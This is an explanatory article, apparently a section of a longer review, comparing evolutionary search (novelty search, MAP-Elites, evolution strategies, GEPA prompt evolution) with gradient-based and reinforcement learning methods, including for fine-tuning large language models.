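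Novelty search can also fail in open spaces. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, it solved the harder maze in only five of 100 runs, not significantly better than the two successes from rewarding closeness to the goal. Robots could now do something new just by wandering to another spot in the empty space outside. Much of novelty search's earlier success had depended on the walls, because a robot inside a closed maze eventually has to learn to navigate it to reach anywhere new.

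A robot's final position is a very convenient measure of behaviour when the task is to reach a place. Novelty search still solved the closed maze consistently when Lehman and Stanley instead recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gave 400 numbers to compare rather than two.

Such and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with networks as large as their Atari players, which took images of the maze as input. Novelty search reached the goal, while the ordinary genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy, DQN and a version of A3C all got stuck. DQN and A3C, the two gradient-based methods, used only their default forms of exploration and might have done better with others. But two evolutionary methods also failed, so evolving the network was not enough, and novelty search succeeded because it changed what the search rewarded.

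### Keeping the best of each type

Novelty search can find a way through a maze, but it doesn't select for speed. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), searches for both variety and good performance. The researcher chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. After placing some random candidates in the grid, the program repeatedly picks one, mutates a copy, tests the copy and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The copy goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the candidate already there.

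Candidates therefore compete only with others of the same type. A mutated copy can belong in a different cell from its parent, so a good gait of one type can be the starting point for another. These methods are called quality-diversity algorithms.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Each gait had 36 parameters. The grid sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg, for a total of 15,625 cells. After 40 million tests in simulation, which took about two weeks on one computer, the grid contained roughly 13,000 gaits.

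The simulated robot was undamaged, so the grid had no record of which gaits would work with a broken leg. A damaged robot tried a gait with a high predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied heavily on a missing leg failed, the robot lowered its predictions for other gaits that used that leg in a similar way. It repeated this until it found a gait whose measured speed was more than 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

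Cully and colleagues tested the robot with a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg or two missing legs. The damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The robot typically found another gait in about a minute, after eight trials, and the gaits it found had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. The same kind of trial-and-error search didn't find working gaits when it searched the 36 parameters directly, without the grid.

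Keeping thousands of gaits was useful because nobody knew in advance which leg would break. The quick recovery depended on a lot of earlier computing, which is typical of quality-diversity methods. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes newer versions that need less computing because they use CMA-ES to propose candidates.

### Tasks that change during training

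Much of the recent evidence in favour of evolution comes from agents that have to learn one task after another. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with several evolutionary methods on tasks that became harder in stages. In one task, a network had to report whether an odd number of its inputs were 1, beginning with two inputs and gaining another after each success. NEAT and CMA-ES completed every level, while PPO completed only the first. But PPO solved the six-input version perfectly when it trained on that version from the start, so it had failed earlier because the task kept changing.

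In another task, a simple ball-shaped robot had to pass seven points in a maze in the right order. NEAT reached five on average, while PPO got stuck at the first. MAP-Elites explored the whole maze but also earned little reward, since visiting many places doesn't teach a robot to visit them in order. With a four-legged robot that first had to learn to walk, NEAT lost its advantage and reached only the first point.

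The maze experiment also included a simple version of PPO designed for changing tasks, which received the position of the next point as an extra input. It got no further than ordinary PPO. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions that were more advanced. Every method had the same amount of computing, and the agent received no signal when the task changed, for example when the environment suddenly reversed the effects of its actions. Each run had either twenty tasks in sequence or two that alternated.

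The aim was to learn each new task well without forgetting the earlier ones. In eight of 18 settings, the evolution strategy balanced the two best, and did significantly better than every gradient-based method. No gradient-based method had a comparable lead in any setting. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten settings, but it always forgot more than the evolution strategy. Ordinary PPO gradually lost its ability to learn. The three modified versions of PPO restored some of that ability, but each forgot more than PPO in over half of the settings.

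Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to the robustness to noise described in the previous section. They added noise to the weights of trained networks and found that the evolution strategy's solutions tolerated the most noise. They then counted how many of the altered networks could solve both the current task and the next one. Methods with higher counts tended to balance learning and remembering better. If solutions to the two tasks lie close together, the strategy can learn the second task without moving far from its solution to the first. This evidence is a correlation, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

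The evolution strategy failed in two settings where the environment reversed the agent's actions. After the change, almost all the noisy copies scored equally badly, so comparing them didn't show how to improve the weights. The genetic algorithm, with a more varied population, learned both versions of those tasks. Rewarding novelty made its population even more adaptable. It found the new path after 57% of changes, up from 11%, on a hard exploration task with a single rewarded path. But averaging the weights of this population produced a network that solved none of the tasks, so getting the benefit required selecting the best individual.

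Gradient-based training still does better on some ordinary tasks. On the half-cheetah, PPO and its variants scored higher than both evolutionary methods, even when the task never changed. In 2017, the evolution strategy matched TRPO on this robot with less experience, though that comparison used a different simulator and an older gradient-based method. Nisioti and colleagues think that the best gaits depend on finely tuned weights, which an evolution strategy tends to miss because it averages over nearby weights. On a set of physics puzzles, however, both evolutionary methods learned better than the gradient-based ones, using networks with over a million parameters that took pixels as input.

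Gradient-based training is therefore still the better choice when experience is hard to gather or a task needs precise control. Evolution is a serious alternative when the task changes without warning, at least for networks of this size.

### Using evolution and gradients together

Evolution and gradient-based training can also be combined. Population-based training runs several gradient-based learners and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Nisioti and colleagues tested it with eight PPO learners, and it had the best balance among the gradient-based methods in eight of their 18 settings. But the population soon lost its variety, and the main benefit came from dividing a fixed amount of computing among the eight learners. Each made only an eighth as many updates, so it had less opportunity to lose its ability to learn. On the half-cheetah, the learners made too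 few updates to learn the task.

Other hybrids use gradients to improve the candidates. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes two, PGA-MAP-Elites and QD-PG, which fill a MAP-Elites grid using both policy gradients and random mutations. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) combines NEAT with a faster inner loop of learning, so the evolved networks can keep adapting. Gradient methods can also borrow from evolution. Nisioti and colleagues suggest adding noise to PPO's weights during training, which might give it some of the evolution strategy's robustness.

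Evolution can also set the problem that gradient-based training then solves. The 2025 work on legged robots used quality-diversity search to produce varied and difficult terrains for a controller to practise on. Researchers have evolved reward functions for social dilemmas. Gradient-based learners maximise the evolved reward, and evolution keeps the reward functions that lead to good results. This uses each method where it is most practical, because backpropagation can adjust millions of weights inside the agent, while evolution needs only a score for each candidate reward.

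## Can evolution fine-tune large language models as well as reinforcement learning does?

Evolution strategies can raise a language model's accuracy about as much as reinforcement learning does on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and some question-answering tasks. Researchers disagree about which method is slightly ahead. There is more agreement that evolution moves the model's weights much further than reinforcement learning does, and in two sets of experiments it also did more damage to the model's earlier abilities. All of these experiments concern fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text.

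### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

Earlier work had mostly used 10,000 or more copies per update to evolve networks with a few million weights, so evolving models a thousand times larger seemed infeasible. Qiu and colleagues tried it with 30 copies per update. They added noise with σ = 0.001 to every weight and used a step size of 0.0005. They left out mirrored pairs, ranked scores and adaptive step sizes to test whether the basic method was enough.

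The program needs only one of the copies in memory at a time. It adds noise to the model layer by layer, collects the model's answers, then regenerates the same noise from its seed and subtracts it. Training therefore takes little more memory than running the model, whereas backpropagation also has to store gradients and intermediate results.

The main test was Countdown. A model given the numbers 49, 41 and 73 and the target 17, for example, might answer 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 such problems and tested them on 2,000 others. They compared evolution with PPO, two implementations of GRPO, and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. Every method learned from the same number of scored answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

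| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

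Evolution did best on every model, by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. It also used the same settings throughout, which is a practical advantage if reinforcement learning needs new settings for each model.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues evolved a seven-billion-parameter model on competition-style problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It became competitive with three published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. However, one of those groups had used different training problems. Qiu and colleagues also chose which versions of their model to report partly by their scores on the test benchmarks, which makes the model look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

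The researchers also evolved models on two kinds of puzzle. A 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, which requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A three-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 2% to between 66% and 70% on four-by-four Sudoku (the paper gives two figures). In the published Sudoku example, the original model copies the sample grid from its instructions, while the evolved one fills in the puzzle. These are large gains, but without a matching reinforcement learning run they don't show that evolution was the better method.

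### Why the comparisons disagree

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown comparison on two of the same models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less. The two groups' Countdown scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
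|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion: evolution | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion: GRPO | 27.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion: evolution | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion: GRPO | 14.9 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, evolution did about equally well in both studies, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from GRPO. Both groups ran these versions of GRPO with the same software library, VERL, so GRPO's settings are a likely cause. Qiu and colleagues tried several settings for PPO and for their other version of GRPO, but say they used a standard configuration for the VERL runs, with a learning rate of 0.000001. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tried four learning rates on a different model and chose a rate ten times higher.

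Small software choices can change results a lot. On the smallest Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues got 13.0% from GRPO with VERL but at most 0.5% with the other implementation. That difference is larger than most gaps between evolution and reinforcement learning.

GRPO's settings can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because on the Qwen model evolution also scored much higher in the second study. The two groups measured success differently. Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation score at any point in training, while Qiu and colleagues tested their evolved models on separate problems after a fixed 500 updates. Reporting the peak inflates the scores of both methods, especially the one whose scores fluctuate more.

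Hoy and colleagues found yet another ranking when they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. After 100 updates, evolution was ahead of GRPO on every task except chemistry, where it scored 68.1% against 74.9%. After 300 updates, it was ahead on all four, with 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown and 76.5% against 74.9% on chemistry.

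This accuracy took a lot of computing. By their estimate, 100 updates of evolution required 3.7 times as many calculations as the GRPO run, and 300 updates about 11 times as many. Evolution needs roughly a quarter as much computing per answer as GRPO, because it doesn't use backpropagation or a second model for comparison. But it scored 600,000 answers in 100 updates, compared with about 40,000 for GRPO. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, where both methods had the same number of answers, evolution would have needed less computing.

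So neither method is reliably more accurate. Evolution's advantages on these tasks are that it uses little memory, is simple, and is easy to spread across many machines.

### Similar answers from very different weights

Hoy and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model's weights by treating them as coordinates and calculating the straight-line distance between the weights before and after training. For Countdown, this distance was 87.3 with evolution and 1.00 with GRPO.

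About 88% of the weights moved by less than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 4% under evolution. GRPO's changes to each weight matrix were concentrated in relatively few patterns, while evolution's were spread over many. The two methods moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

To test whether such different models were separate solutions with worse models in between, Hoy and colleagues blended them, taking for instance 75% of each weight from the evolved model and 25% from the GRPO model. Accuracy did not drop sharply on any task, and the blends often did as well as the two originals or better. This is what one would expect if both methods had made much the same useful change and evolution had also made large changes that barely affect the trained tasks.

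### A random walk with a small useful part

Most of that extra movement is the sideways noise in each update. With standardised scores, the noise has a length of about α√(d/N), where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of copies.

The next update uses fresh noise. In a space with billions of dimensions, two independent random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. After T updates, the expected distance from the start is therefore about

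√( α²dT / N ).

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and a model with about four billion weights. A calculation from these settings, not taken from their paper, gives a length of 8.66 for each update and a distance of 86.6 after 100 updates. The measured distance was 87.3. If all the updates had pointed the same way, the distance would have been 866.

They also trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 evolutionary updates per task. The table compares the same calculation with their measurements. It also gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that neither method used for training. MMLU accuracy was 77.5% at the start.

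| After training on | Calculated distance, evolution | Measured distance, evolution | Measured distance, GRPO | MMLU, evolution | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| BoolQ | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

The agreement is close, even though the formula uses no information about the tasks. In longer runs of 500 updates, the squared distance grew almost linearly, at 96% of the predicted rate for the Qwen model and 102% for a Llama model. The large weight matrices followed the formula closely, but some small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers did not. Qiu and colleagues had already noticed that the changes in most of their Countdown models closely resembled a random walk.

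The model still learns because each update also moves it along the gradient, by at most α on average in the approximation that Hoy and colleagues use. Over 100 updates, this useful movement can total at most 0.075, less than a thousandth of the length of the random movement, but its direction stays consistent while that of the random movement keeps changing.

This explains how the two methods can reach similar accuracy with such different weights. It also implies that moving the weights a very short distance in the right direction raised Countdown accuracy from about 20% to 75%, so the original model must already have been close to a good solution.

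### Forgetting

The random walk could harm performance on other tasks, because weights that barely matter for Countdown may matter for them. Over the four tasks, MMLU accuracy fell by 3.7 points under evolution and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, evolution raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. This is weaker evidence, because IFEval has only 541 prompts and a dozen of them can shift the score by more than two points. Still, it suggests that evolution doesn't reduce every ability.

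Abdi and colleagues tracked how much a model forgot while training on a single task. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. With evolution, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling with further training, to about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

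That pattern fits the random walk well. Once the model has learned the task, the useful movement shrinks, but every update still adds the same amount of noise. Standardising the scores contributes to this because it scales tiny, accidental differences between the copies up to the same overall spread as real ones. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, by contrast, weights trained with GRPO stopped moving away from their starting point after about 50 steps.

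Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and density of the weight changes, but their evidence is a correlation in one model with one test of earlier ability. Hoy and colleagues tested this more directly by moving a model further along evolution's direction and along random directions. Accuracy on MMLU and IFEval fell similarly in both cases. At equal distances, GRPO's direction harmed these abilities more. GRPO caused less forgetting because it moved the model only a short distance.

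Models trained with evolution also got worse at earlier tasks in the sequence. Averaged over three runs, their Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, although the runs varied widely. Under GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with a Llama model, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under evolution and rose slightly under GRPO. Evolution did better on chemistry in the three Qwen runs, finishing at 73.8% against GRPO's 66.1%.

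Hoy and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how much training on one task changed the model's outputs on the other three. On average, the change on the other tasks was 0.53 times the change on the trained task for evolution, and 0.23 times for GRPO. The figure for evolution is very uncertain because it varied so much between the three runs. After training on Countdown alone, evolution had changed the model's outputs on Countdown slightly less than GRPO had. Qiu and colleagues likewise found low KL divergence when they evolved a model to give short answers, so a large change in the weights doesn't always mean a large change in what the model writes.

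These results seem to contradict Nisioti and colleagues' finding that, in small networks, an evolution strategy often balanced learning and remembering better than PPO did. A possible reason is that, according to the formula, the squared distance grows with d/N, the number of weights per copy. This was about 130 million for the four-billion-parameter model, far more than the total number of weights in the small networks. A small network trained from scratch also has only a few earlier tasks to forget, while a pretrained language model has a huge range of abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

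The same formula suggests some remedies. Stopping early helps, and Hoy and colleagues chose 100 updates per task instead of 300 because the longer runs badly damaged performance on earlier tasks. Using four times as many copies would halve the random distance but take four times as much computation per update. A smaller step size would also reduce the distance but slow learning. Averaging over more copies looks most promising where computing power is plentiful, and methods such as EGGROLL reduce the computation that large populations need.

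### Are good models common near a pretrained one?

If so little useful movement is enough, good solutions may be easy to find. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this in *Neural Thickets* by adding random noise to the weights of pretrained models, without further updates. They measured the share of each model's noisy copies that beat the original on a task by a given margin. That share increased with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

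Most of the better copies were specialists. A copy that improved at mathematics might get worse at chemistry, and this specialisation was stronger in larger models. Gan and Isola call such a neighbourhood a thicket because many different useful models lie close together. A small or untrained model has so few good neighbours that they are very hard to find.

They reproduced the effect with a tiny network that predicted the next point on a curve. After they trained it on several kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different plausible continuations. Without that training, the changes made almost no difference. When they trained it only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect on lines, and randomly changing its weights produced little variety. So a thicket seems to depend on varied pretraining, and isn't limited to language.

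Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, tests them on a small set of examples and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt uses the most common answer. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to eight billion parameters. On 200 GPUs, it took 3.2 minutes to bring a seven-billion-parameter model to 70% on Countdown.

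Voting explains much of this. RandOpt did substantially worse when it kept only the best copy, and giving the other methods 50 votes improved them too. In one Countdown comparison, PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy all reached about 79% with voting. Comparing RandOpt with ordinary PPO and GRPO, which answer only once, therefore favours RandOpt. Gan and Isola also trained a single model on the 50 copies' answers, and it kept most of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

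Part of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, a three-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% with RandOpt. On 19.0% of the questions, RandOpt only fixed the format of a correct answer that the checker had rejected, and on another 12.3% it corrected a wrong answer. GRPO's gains also came from both better formatting and better answers. Formatting could affect every result in this section, since a model can gain many points by learning to put its answer in the right place.

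### Do the weights need to change at all?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* but disputed the explanation for them. They first added noise to only one of a model's many layers and recovered much of the improvement. They then left the weights unchanged and altered only the final scores from which the model picks its next token.

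Each member of the group gets its own random list of small bonuses and penalties, one for every token in the vocabulary, which it uses for every question. One list might make the word "therefore" slightly more likely, and another might make it less likely. As in RandOpt, a small set of examples is used to choose which members to keep, and those members vote on the answer. On the MATH-500 problems, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of copies with noisy weights reached 74.7%.

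A larger comparison followed Gan and Isola's original procedure, with 5,000 members per method. The two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Of the other six, random token preferences did significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting are enough to produce the gains, even without hidden experts among the nearby weights.

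For strong models, even the selection step added little. Sampling repeatedly from the original model and taking a vote scored 77.7% on MATH-500. Weaker models benefited from selection because too many of their unfiltered answers were wrong, but some of their gains didn't reflect real skill at the task. When classifying chemical reactions, a small model improved mainly by choosing the most common class for 76% of the examples, and it still did worse than a program that always chose that class.

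These experiments undermine RandOpt as evidence for a thicket, but they don't rule one out. Dufour and colleagues tested language models of up to seven billion parameters and explicitly left open whether the surrounding weights have useful structure. Their explanation only partly applies to evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues' evolved models answered each question once, so voting can't explain why the three-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown. A shift in token preferences might explain some of that gain.

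In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose instead that fine-tuning mostly switches on abilities the model already has. They trained one list of numbers for each layer and added it to the layer's output, using the same numbers for every question. This raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 74.5%. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method trained about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

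A constant shift is the same for every question, so the original model must already be able to tell questions apart. In one model whose developers had published versions from throughout its pretraining, the shift worked for sorting texts into categories in early versions, but it helped with science questions only in much later ones.

On this view, a random change to the weights helps when it pushes the model into the region where an ability switches on. Gröger and colleagues measured the width of these regions for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, and then searched for each behaviour using 300 randomly altered copies of the model. They found copies that reliably improved the behaviour in only 17% of cases in the widest quarter of regions, and in none in the narrowest quarter.

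Their repeat of the search on GSM8K also suggests that useful copies are less common. They kept the 20 best of 300 copies and tested them on new questions. They found at least one real improvement in 12 of 18 models, but on average only about a fifth of the selected copies were still better than the original. Many had done well on the first set of questions only by luck.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

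An evolution strategy can work even when good models are rare. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, the model kept improving even when nearly every copy was worse than the current version. A dense thicket of good models might help in the first few rounds, but it can't explain the later progress.

A better explanation is that only a few directions affect the score, so noise in all the others does little harm even with only 30 copies. Gan and Isola describe supporting work by Liang and colleagues, who found that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning language models.

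It is still uncertain how few directions might be involved. Gan and Isola mention a study by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters. The constant shifts that Gröger and colleagues found also suggest a small number, although finding them required gradients in that study. If pretraining is what makes these directions so effective, 30 copies would be far too few to train a language model from random weights. Consistent with this, EGGROLL needed a very large population to do so.

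### Searching a smaller set of numbers

If only a few directions matter, adding noise to every weight may be wasteful. Several earlier attempts evolved only a small part of the model. Qiu and colleagues describe one that used CMA-ES on the 325 parameters of a final layer, and another that evolved up to 1,600 numbers in small additions to the weight matrices.

Daria Korotyshova and colleagues took this idea further in *ESSA* (2025). Their method builds on LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a simpler matrix to each. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. ESSA keeps the added matrix's patterns fixed and evolves only its singular values. If the added matrix has eight patterns, there are only eight numbers to adjust, even if the original weight matrix has 16 million.

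Hoy and colleagues cite ESSA as evidence that such restrictions make evolution more practical for large models. However, adjusting the singular values can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the fixed patterns. If a task needs a change that those patterns don't include, the search can't produce it.

A smaller search should also reduce forgetting. By the random-walk formula, 10,000 evolved numbers would drift about 0.14 in 100 updates, instead of 87, with the same step size and number of copies. The two distances aren't strictly comparable, since changing one singular value alters a whole matrix. But the noise could no longer spread into billions of unrelated directions, which is the main suspected cause of forgetting in the experiments above.

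### Rewards that depend on several answers

Evolution may have a clearer advantage in improving a property of the model as a whole, such as how accurately it predicts whether it can answer a question. Suppose a program asks a model "Do you know the capital of Australia?" and, in a separate conversation, "What is the capital of Australia?" The first answer is right only if it matches what the model does in the second conversation, so "yes" is right if the model answers "Canberra" and "no" is right if it answers "Sydney".

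An evolution strategy can handle this without modification. Each copy answers both questions for a large set of facts, and the program gives it one score for how often its claims match its performance. The score also has to reward correct answers, because a model that could answer nothing correctly and always reported this would otherwise get full marks.

GRPO normally compares several replies from the same model to one question, so the replies can differ but share one underlying state of knowledge. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about confidence. They suggest evolving models on measures such as semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. Noisy copies of a model can differ in confidence, so evolution can select among them directly.

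They also claim that reinforcement learning can't do this kind of training at all, which is too strong. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights, and a researcher could reward a "yes" or "no" according to how often the current model answers the question correctly. Gradient methods can also adjust the probabilities behind a model's confidence, if someone works out a suitable objective. Evolution is more convenient here because it needs only a score for each copy of the model, however many answers go into that score.

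## Can evolving an agent's prompts and code replace training its weights?

Evolving the text and code around a language model can sometimes replace training its weights. This works best when trials take a lot of time or money and the model already has most of the ability the task needs. When the model lacks that ability, training the weights usually achieves more, and some of the best recent results come from doing both.

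The instructions, tools, stored notes and control code around a model make up its harness. Evolutionary search can change the harness while the weights stay frozen, so it works even on commercial models whose weights are secret.

### A language model in place of random noise

In each round, a program picks a parent from a pool of candidates, and a language model (the proposer) writes a changed version of it. An evaluator runs the new version on some tasks and scores it. Versions that do well join the pool as possible parents. Evolution through Large Models, an early example, used language models trained on code to mutate programs (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026).

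A proposer can use details of how an agent failed, whereas an evolution strategy draws its noise without them. Suppose an agent's program crashes because it looks for a file in the wrong folder. It scores 0, as it would for many other mistakes, but the error message includes the name of the missing file, and a language model can often use that to fix the problem in one edit.

The drawback is that a proposer tends to suggest only changes that look plausible given its training.

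### How GEPA evolves a prompt

The best-known prompt optimiser of this kind is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for systems that call a language model at several points. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) contrasts it with two earlier methods. OPRO uses a language model as a general-purpose optimiser of prompts, and EvoPrompt applies evolutionary operators to them. GEPA also gives the language model that proposes new prompts a record of what happened when the system ran.

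GEPA divides the training examples into one set for finding mistakes and another for comparing candidates. Each round then has five steps:

1. Pick a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one of its prompts, taking them in turn, and run the system on a small batch of examples.
3. Collect the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors or a list of requirements that the answer failed to meet.
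4. Give all this to the proposer, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. If its score is higher, test it on the comparison set and add it to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

The choice of parent in the first step matters a lot. Suppose candidate A solves the first two of three problems, B solves only the third, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every problem and better on one. It keeps B, despite its low average, because no other candidate solves the third problem. Each remaining candidate's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to the number of problems on which it has the top score, so A has a two-thirds chance and B a one-third chance. On four tasks, searching with this rule raised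 a model's average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always picked the candidate with the best average.

One of the systems searches for documents twice before answering a question. The starting prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The evolved prompt fills most of a page. It explains that the second search should look for whatever the first one missed. For example, if the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

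### Comparing GEPA with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. GRPO used 24,000 trials per task. The table shows test scores.

| Task | Original model | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
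| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, though by less than a point on LiveBench-Math. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer trials is based only on the 678 trials that GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench. Over whole runs, it used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer trials than GRPO. GEPA used most of its trials to compare candidates rather than to find mistakes, so a more efficient way of comparing them could reduce the total further.

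Some of GRPO's results look weak. After 24,000 trials, it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result when they trained all the weights instead of small additions to them. But GRPO's scores in the Countdown experiments varied so much between research groups that better settings might narrow the gap.

Unlike new weights, an evolved prompt can also be used with a different model. Prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts evolved directly for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it to 65.2.

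As with the evolution of weights, some of the improvement comes from formatting. In a single run reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the MATH-500 problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The evolved prompt included instructions to give only the final answer after the reasoning, and to follow formatting rules such as using exact values instead of decimals. These instructions turned nearly correct answers into correct ones and made the responses about a third shorter. This is useful, but it isn't the same as getting better at mathematics.

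### Where evolved prompts fall short

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's first author, write in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that changing a model's context can't usually match the gains from changing its weights. This is the most important qualification of GEPA's results. Their method alternates between the two. GEPA evolves four or eight prompts for the current model, then reinforcement learning makes six updates to the weights while the model practises with all of those prompts.

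Tiwari and colleagues tested the finished system's evolved prompts and trained weights separately on a hard version of HoVer. The evolved prompts scored 10.6% with the original weights, the trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, and the two together scored 21.2%. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. They think this is because their starting model for mathematics was worse at following instructions.

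Evolved prompts can help reinforcement learning get started. If every answer to a question fails, all the rewards are equal and a method like GRPO has nothing to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues created this situation by having a model find a path through a network of points. With reinforcement learning alone, the success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With evolved prompts, the model began to succeed at around step 50, because the proposer could improve the prompts using written feedback on where each path had gone wrong.

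The combination also reached reinforcement learning's best accuracy in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps on three other tasks. At equal reward, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% smaller. When the prompt holds some of the information about a task, the weights don't have to change as much, and the model keeps more of its ability to learn the next task.

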